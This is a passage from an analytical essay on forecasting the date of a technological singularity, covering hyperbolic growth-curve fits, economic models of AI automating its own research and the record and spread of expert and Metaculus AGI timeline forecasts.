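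dL/dt = ((1−α)/α)BL².

This is the equation from the previous section with ε equal to 1, so a population ten times as large has ten times the growth rate. Kremer compared this with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. The model also accounts for differences between regions that had no contact with each other. Technology advanced fastest in Eurasia and Africa, which had the most people, and more slowly in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This regional pattern is useful evidence for the mechanism because it does not come from fitting a curve to the world total.

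The first equation stopped holding when incomes rose well above subsistence and parents chose to have fewer children. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth has fallen by half since its peak in 1968.

But output can also pay for research and equipment, so growth can feed on itself without more births. Johansen and Sornette show that knowledge and capital can reach infinity together with a constant population, even if neither could do so alone. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman imagines an economy that doubles its labour, capital, skills and technology in one generation. Output rises fourfold, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, all four triple in the next generation and output rises ninefold.

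The number of workers is no longer growing as fast as output. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively for labour, because firms can use the machines' output to build more machines.

### Other data, other dates

Johansen and Sornette fitted the population from year 0 to 1998 with a curve whose exponent could vary, and the curve diverged in 2078. The same method gave 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices. They then added oscillations that become faster as the date approaches. The best fit for population diverged in 2056, though they also found a solution at 2079. To test how much the result depended on particular data points, they repeated the fit with some removed from either end. Seven of the eight versions supported a date of 2052, give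 or take ten years, but the series that ended in 1970 gave a clearly different result.

That margin of ten years is too narrow. The oscillations add three adjustable numbers to a curve fitted to few points, so it would fit more closely even if the oscillations were an accident. Johansen and Sornette interpret the date as a change of regime and the slowdown since 1970 as the beginning of that change. They may be right, but if both faster and slower growth count as signs of an approaching transition, it is hard to see what population data could be evidence against one.

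The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits growth curves to estimates of world output since two million BC. In the May 2000 revision, the best hyperbola reaches infinity in 2004 and misses the data by 10 per cent on average, while a sum of four exponentials misses by 1.8 per cent. Hanson preferred a model with three modes of growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and would eventually double every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. None of these modes reaches infinity, so his date for a singularity is the start of another, faster mode.

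To estimate the date of the next speed-up, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes. The four-exponential version gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier mode he used, and his preferred version gives 1976, 1996 or 2072. If the next speed-up resembled past ones, output would then double every one to three weeks. He also refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900. The doubling time of the industrial mode hardly changed, but the year it becomes dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. He concluded that timing estimates are less reliable than growth-rate estimates.

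Growth since 2000 has not matched even the more reliable part of Hanson's forecast. That year he put the doubling time of the world economy at about 15 years and expected it to shorten, but on Roodman's figures the next doubling took until 2019. By December 2000 Hanson was more cautious, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

Roodman's own model covers world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, to accelerating growth. When he ran it from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one of twenty simulated histories, and had still not done so by 5000 CE in others. When he started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. This range allows for random shocks and imprecision in the fit, but not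 for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

He tested the model by fitting it, for each date, to earlier data only and comparing its predictions with what happened. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, so this pattern is evidence against it. In a simpler curve that he drew towards 2047, output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, or about 11 per cent a year. The world economy has not grown nearly that fast in any year since he wrote.

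The date depends heavily on which period the data cover. Yakovenko fitted the same equation to population before 1700 and to population between 1700 and 2000, and the two resulting dates were 1,100 years apart.

| Source | Data | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, 0 to 1958 | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | Population, 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | Population, 0 to 1998 | 2052 ± 10 years |
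| Hanson, hyperbola | Output since 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Hanson, next growth mode | Output since 2 million BC | 1963 to 2162 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 years |
| Yakovenko, early period | Population to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later period | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

### How much a fitted curve can support

The acceleration itself is well established. Johansen and Sornette report that the population took more than 1,600 years to double from about 300 million, but 39 years to double from 3 billion to 6 billion. Only enormous errors in the ancient figures could remove a difference that large.

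Estimating a date requires much better data. Roodman estimates output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Before 1800 the output series is mostly population converted into dollars, so it provides little independent support for a fit to population. Historians know the early populations only roughly. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates many of these researchers use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Johansen and Sornette add that the population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression. Some of the smoothness that makes a curve fit so well may therefore come from how scholars filled the gaps. An error too small to affect the general picture can still change ε enough to move the date by decades.

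The choice of equation matters too, since a double exponential like Kurzweil's also accelerates but never reaches infinity. Even where a hyperbola fits well, it may be only an approximation. In the population model of *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), the hyperbola is valid only while the population is small, so it fails as the date approaches. Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy adds natural resources that the economy uses up, and the simulated explosion turns into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that human growth is unstable and could end in either an explosion or a collapse.

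Coefficient Giving makes a more modest argument that doesn't require fitting a curve. Growth has become much faster before, for reasons economists do not fully understand, so people should assign some probability to that happening again. This is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect the change in 2047 rather than 2147.

### Looking for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus instead asked what the economy would look like if computing were about to cause explosive growth. He then checked whether the actual economy fit that description.

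In his model, producers combine information inputs, such as computers and software, with other inputs. Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily producers replace one kind of input with the other when relative prices change. If the relative price of information inputs halves and σ is 1.5, producers buy so much more of them that spending on them rises by 41 per cent relative to spending on other inputs. If σ is 0.5, relative spending falls by 29 per cent. When σ is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and overall growth speeds up. The inputs that improve slowly hold growth back if σ is below 1, however cheap computing becomes.

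An approaching singularity should show up in several statistics well before output explodes. Productivity should grow faster, and capital, especially information capital, should receive a rising share of income. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing. The trends that ran in the predicted direction were too slow to suggest that a singularity was near.

Nordhaus's tests improve on the long curves because they use modern data and examine a particular mechanism. But past measurements of σ may give little warning, because σ may stay below 1 for decades while machines can replace people in only a few tasks, then rise quickly once they can do most of the rest. His data also come from before companies began to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Repeating his tests on the years since then would show whether that spending has begun to raise productivity growth and capital's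 share of income.

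## Does AI that improves AI make the date nearer or harder to predict?

Curves fitted to human growth give a date only if something keeps growth accelerating. The most likely candidate is the loop Good described, in which AI does the research that improves AI. If this loop is strong enough, decades of progress could take a year or two. Otherwise, research speeds up for a while and then slows again. Some estimates of the loop's strength are high enough for the faster outcome and others are not, so the loop makes early dates more likely without ruling out late ones.

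### How the loop works

Economists often describe research with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to study a slowdown in computing. They took E to be the computation spent on experiments. Here E is research labour, and A is the quality of AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures the returns to more research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. As before, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so that

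growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

With a fixed staff, growth slows as A rises, so laboratories have kept up the pace by hiring more people.

Once AI can do all the research, the staff grows without hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

The difference λ − β is the ε of the hyperbolic equation. If it is positive, the growth rate of progress rises over time. If it is zero, the rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If it is negative, the rate falls.

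Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. This ratio exceeds 1 exactly when ε is positive, since ε = β(r − 1). Knowing r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but calculating how fast also requires β.

Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. It is easy to confuse with λ/β because both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, and they are nearly equal when β is close to 1. But if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

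### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) apply this model to an explosion driven by software alone. They focus on software because a laboratory can use a better AI system for research almost at once, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know how AI laboratories work but also have a commercial interest in the subject.

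Their values for r come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three fields of AI with the growth in research labour. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. When software quality doubles, the larger AI workforce speeds up progress by a factor of 2.64, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it by a factor of 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.

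Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software is improving. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. They assume that r stays at this level and that nothing else holds research back. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

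The value of λ looks too high. Ord and Tadepalli both cap λ at 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.72 and ε would fall from 0.39 to 0.28, making the wait until the formula diverges 40 per cent longer. An estimate above 1 may mean that Ho and Whitfill's method attributes to researchers gains that came from something else. Chan and colleagues point to a likely source, the rapid growth in computing power over the same years, since some improvements, such as the transformer, save far more computation in large models than in small ones. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers than the historical data suggest.

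Other problems could push the estimate either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, so they missed relevant work in neighbouring fields if they drew the boundary too narrowly. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and counting these could raise r. Economists have tested such equations only on industries whose technology improved by a few per cent a year.

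The 17-month calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from the present pace of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If AI systems reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than they do today, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. Progress might jump when AI systems took over the research, before the first round of the loop was complete.

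### When r is close to 1

Li and colleagues use the same equation to ask how widely the date could vary. Once AI does all the research, the wait until the formula reaches infinity is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. The table gives this wait for various values of r, with β = 1.01 and g set to match a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| r | Wait after full automation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months |
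| 1.5 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |
| 1 or less | never |

Reducing r from 2 to 1.5 delays the date by seven months, while reducing it from 1.05 to 1.01 delays it by more than forty years. No existing data could distinguish 1.05 from 1.01.

For one of the three fields, Ho and Whitfill estimate a 90 per cent chance that r is between 0.727 and 2.094. Using a probability distribution that matches this interval, Li and colleagues found a 74.3 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. In the cases where it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15 per cent of them take more than five years and 7.4 per cent take more than ten. (The median is close to the 17 months that Chan and colleagues calculated for a tenfold speed-up, but this is a coincidence.)

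As with the growth curves, the average wait is infinite even when only cases with r above 1 are counted, because r can be arbitrarily close to 1. Li and colleagues say these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast about AI.

The result also depends on the interval they chose, which comes from computer vision, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. Using it in the same calculation raises the probability that r exceeds 1 to about 97 per cent, cuts the median wait to about seven months, and leaves a wait of more than ten years in little more than 1 per cent of cases. Language models are closer to the systems that now do research, but the transformer's dependence on scale was found in language models, so growing computing power may have inflated the language-model estimate in particular.

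Even someone who knew r exactly could not predict the month. Li and colleagues assume that improvements arrive at random moments, at a rate that rises with A. If each improvement adds 1 per cent to software quality, chance events largely cancel out, and nine times in ten the formula diverges between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each one doubles software quality, the range is about 10 to 32 months, and if each multiplies it by ten, about 7 to 57 months. Waiting does not help much, because as the event approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in months but stays the same as a proportion of the time left.

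They also work out when an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Their observer has unrealistic advantages, such as seeing every improvement as it happens and knowing how fast improvements arrived at the start. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, this observer can decide after about seven months on average, with about ten months left. If each improvement is a doubling, deciding takes about 17 months, with less than two left.

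### Computing power and data

In the model so far, research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this limit in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they make the leading models more powerful to the same degree, so a laboratory can still run only as many full-scale experiments as before.

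No one knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model. But developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might find better ways to do this. According to Tadepalli, estimates of how well labour can replace computing power in research range from not at all to quite easily. The answer affects the date more than the exact value of r does. If labour cannot replace experiments, millions of AI researchers would mostly wait for computers, and growth in computing power would again determine the pace of progress.

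A shortage of data could also slow progress. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Practice on problems with checkable answers has worked in mathematics and programming. It can partly replace internet text in AI research too, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. This kind of practice is less suited to biology, where many answers require slow experiments on living things.

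An explosion could therefore happen in some fields long before others. Ord similarly argues that a system's measured time horizon could become infinite even if the system could not learn continually or think creatively, because an infinite horizon means only that it never fails at the kind of task in the test. Someone who uses progress in AI research to date Good's intelligence explosion might name a year well before machines surpass people at everything.

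### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The basic model treats doubling efficiency as equivalent to doubling the research staff. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

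Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly, because the slower of the two determines the long-run result. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but then waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the same computers have to handle all of them, so total AI labour does not grow.

Each kind therefore has its own r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has improved about 2.5x a year and staff has grown about 2.4x a year. The ratio of the two rates, measured in logarithms, is 1.07.

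For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Using the task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still requires people. After accounting for how easily one research task can substitute for another, he calculates a return of 3.45. This figure depends on the assumption that real research has the same mix of long and short tasks as a set of 96 test tasks.

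Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Only efficiency failed to exceed 1 in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates and the underlying data are noisy. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. No draw produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, while 85 per cent did when it was in the fastest fifth.

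In this model AI never takes over all the research, yet progress can still accelerate without limit if the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Forecasters who expect no acceleration before full automation may therefore predict it too late. In a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, which covers hardware as well as software, sufficiently fast automation can also cause an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

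Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and that need could prevent an explosion the model allows. It also counts an AI with better research judgement than any human only as an efficient worker, but one that chose much better projects might speed up research in ways the model does not capture.

### The time one round takes

Ord points to the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain helps immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before the system can help with the next one, and the largest training runs can take three months or more.

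Suppose every round of self-improvement takes three months and squares the system's ability, from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. This growth is far faster than exponential, yet ability is still finite after a year, when four rounds have taken place, and after ten years or a hundred. Ord proves that if every round takes the same amount of time, ability cannot reach infinity on any date, however much each round adds.

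To reach infinity by a certain date, the system would have to complete infinitely many rounds of improvement before then, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of computers that speed up their own designers, the total time is finite. If the tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

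Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can approach zero. An AI system can already rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes improve only a small part of the system. Better pre-training takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines might take decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a fast exponential once they can get no shorter, and finally level off.

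Li and colleagues reach a matching result by adding a deployment delay, so that the AI workforce at any moment runs software from some fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, prevents the formula from reaching infinity, whatever the value of r. They prove this only for models in which every gain passes through the delay, so it might not hold if some gains took effect immediately.

Growth with a delay is still extremely fast. When r exceeds 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become 100 times as good would be 10,000 times as good about six months later and 100 million times as good after about a year. The curve stays finite, so a forecaster would have to choose a threshold to get a date. The choice would hardly matter, because the curve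 would pass most plausible thresholds within a few months of each other.

A floor on the generation time has a larger effect on what we can learn from measurements. Ord shows that no finite stretch of data can establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on how the system behaves at levels it has not yet reached. Evidence that r exceeds 1 over some range is a reason to expect an explosion but does not prove that one will happen. He suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

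### How much of the research AI does now

Laboratories have begun to publish figures on AI's share of their work. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. It also divided its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 per cent of this work with only high-level human supervision, compared with about 1 per cent early in the year. At OpenAI in mid-August, AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

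None of these figures measures E, the effective amount of research labour. An agent that runs for three days may produce less than a person does in one, and writing code is only part of research. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI warns in its own report that growth in computing power accounts for some of the increase in activity, and that people still steer the work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

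In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper concludes that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached that point, though newer systems are probably getting close. Chan and colleagues also tentatively extrapolate METR's time horizons to suggest that by mid-2028, AI could complete research projects that take a person several months. They take full automation within the next few years seriously but do not predict it.

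### Before and after full automation

As long as people do part of the research, their speed limits how much AI can accelerate it. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 per cent as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 80 per cent, research would be five times as fast, and at 95 per cent it would be twenty times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is more than 1.35 times, perhaps because AI also speeds up work that people still lead.

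Such a speed-up moves the date by a few years at most if the date was already near. In the earlier example of a millionfold increase in effective compute, the wait was 5.7 years with algorithms improving 3x a year. If AI doubled the speed of research on algorithms, the wait would fall to 3.9 years, and a tenfold speed-up would cut it to 1.1 years. Faster research on algorithms does not change the growth in computing power, which contributes over half of the progress in the original case.

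After full automation, the range of possible dates is much wider. If r is well above 1 and experiments need little extra computing power, the singularity might follow within months. If r is 1.05 and the pace doesn't jump at the start, the feedback loop would take more than a decade to produce runaway growth, and ordinary growth in computing power could bring the singularity sooner.

AI researchers could still speed up progress if r were below 1. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8, and that full automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. The pace then declines but stays above its old level until software is 100,000 times as good, which takes about two and a half years. At the old pace, the same improvement would have taken more than six years. AI could therefore pass the level that a forecaster calls the singularity even without a sustained explosion.

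Companies could also use only part of the AI workforce to make AI more capable. In the model of Li and colleagues, permanently moving half of that workforce to other work, such as safety research, multiplies the wait by 2^λ. If λ is 1.40, the wait becomes 2.6 times as long, so 17 months would become almost four years.

Unless r is very low or computing power is severely short, the singularity in these cases comes within a few years of full automation. Most of the uncertainty about the calendar year then comes from the date of full automation, which the loop can bring forward only once AI does a substantial share of the research. If AI can't do that share until 2060 because researchers first need an idea that nobody has had, the singularity will not come in the 2030s, even with an r of 1.9.

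## How far have forecasts missed, and how far apart are they now?

People rely on forecasters to judge when AI might take over its own research, but forecasters have a poor record, and some of their predicted dates have passed without it happening. The median date in the best-known series of expert surveys moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Central estimates given since the end of 2024 range from 2028 to 2098. Much of that range comes from different definitions, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions.

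### Deadlines that have passed and deadlines still open

Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody has yet, so his date was at least 26 years too early. Kurzweil's early forecast that a personal computer would match the brain in 2012 has also failed.

Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is still open. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay with later comments, he wrote that the range still seemed reasonable to him in 2003. The original essay's abstract also forecast that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. This forecast is much harder to check. If a machine of 2023 could have run a superhuman mind but nobody knew how to program it, readers could disagree about whether the means existed.

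In 2003 Vinge also said he thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that programmers might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He advised people to watch progress in large software projects and in applying ideas from biology to large networks of processors. Neural networks are an example of the second, and their improvement since then makes his window look more plausible than it did in 2003, though it falls far short of showing that the singularity will happen by 2030.

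A hardware forecast from the same period did better. At the 1992 workshop Vinge describes in his essay, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is roughly right, supercomputers reached that level within that period.

Bostrom (1998) made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. Neither that date nor Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 have passed.

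All the failed dates for the singularity itself were too early, because a forecast can be proved too late only when the event happens, and it has not happened. The list of failures would therefore look one-sided even if forecasters were just as likely to be too late as too early.

Forecasts of smaller milestones can be too early or too late. Before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a group of forecasters predicted the best score that AI would achieve by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The score reported for o3, 24 per cent, exceeded their median prediction a year early. This is evidence that people underestimated progress on that test, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, because a test can turn out to be easier for machines than the work it was supposed to represent.

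### What the old predictions have in common

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he used that year. He did not adjust dates for slightly weaker or stronger AI.

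Reducing predictions to single years makes them easy to compare but loses information. The rule would turn Vinge's window into 2017, which has passed, although the window is still open.

Of the 95 dates, 34 (36 per cent) lay 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasters' dates were commonly fifty years apart, and seven lay beyond 2100. Fifteen predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times had been much the same as those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it.

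Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts did no better than anyone else. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, this time counting predictions 10 to 25 years ahead.

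| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers named near dates twice as often as other AI researchers, although the table has few predictions from each group. This may be because they know more about the problem, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

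A habit of saying "about twenty years" looks like bias, because a forecaster with real knowledge of the date should predict a shorter wait as it approaches. The habit makes sense in one case, when AI depends on a single missing idea. In the earlier example, where the idea has a 3 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the median wait is still 23 years after a decade without success. A forecaster who believes this can honestly give the same answer for a whole career, but that answer reflects how rare such discoveries are and gives no information about how close the next one is.

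Armstrong and Sotala distinguish forecasts of hard work from forecasts of insight. Managers can often estimate how long a large project will take because they have seen many others finish. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since the nineteenth century, and they at least know exactly what needs proving. AI forecasters get almost no feedback, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

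Armstrong and Sotala's database also over-represents people who wanted to publish a date. The known public predictions from before 1980 were mostly too early. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people, and it suggests that most computer scientists then did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which was correct. The database counts the survey as one prediction, so its many cautious answers together carry the same weight as one enthusiast's prediction.

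### How fast the medians move

Surveys avoid part of this problem because researchers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. A second question is about the full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

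Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the latest survey, gives the year in which the combined forecast for the first question reaches 50 per cent. The 2016 forecast was 2061. The table shows the later surveys. Its earlier dates for the second question come from Sarma and colleagues.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
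| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

From 2016 to 2022 the first date moved by two years. In the fourteen months to October 2023 it moved by another twelve, and the date for every occupation moved by 48 years. AI Impacts used mostly identical questions in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, but the number of participants rose from about 700 to 2,778 and the number of publication venues they came from rose from two to six. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and may have changed many people's minds, but we can't tell from the medians alone why the dates moved.

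The gap between the columns is harder to explain than the movement. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The definition of full automation requires only that people could build such machines. Sarma and colleagues interpret it as also requiring that the machines be in economic use, which would justify a delay. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

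AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so nobody had to reconcile the answers. Perhaps people think of surgeons and judges when they read "occupation" and of a test when they read "task". AI Impacts also asks some people for the year in which an event reaches a given probability and others for the probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing can shift the date by ten to fifteen years, so these answers don't justify preferring 2042 to 2050. The direction of the change is better supported, since it appears under both definitions.

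The 2024 survey went to 19,874 email addresses, and 10 per cent replied. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at those companies, so having too few company staff in the survey could make its median forecast later. Company staff see unpublished systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

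AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, more than eighteen months after respondents gave their answers. Some of its shorter-range forecasts will be easier to judge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which participants collectively gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

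Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people enter predictions and can revise them at any time, have recently moved the other way. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, which implies a date around 2030, even under a definition that includes robotics tests. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system". The forecast date therefore moved about two years later in about a year, so the event seemed slightly further away.

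Neither movement can simply be extrapolated, because a forecaster who was confident that new evidence next year would make the median earlier should make it earlier today. But past revisions do suggest how uncertain the current median is. If a median can move twelve years in fourteen months, planning around the exact year would be unwise.

### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. His 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median of 2034 for a lower bar, AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs.

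The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI strictly, as AI that is better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

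| Forecast | Event | Central date | Condition or spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | System that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | July 2026 figure |
| Metaculus, harder question | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 figure |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% range from about 2029 to after 2126 |
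| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to do every task | 2042 | Answers from December 2024 |
| Superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 | If before 2100 |
| Experts on the same panel | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | If before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 | Answers from December 2024 |

None of these rows gives a date for the singularity as Kurzweil defines it. Ord's event comes closest to Vinge's definition. A system that met the criteria of the easier Metaculus question might change very little.

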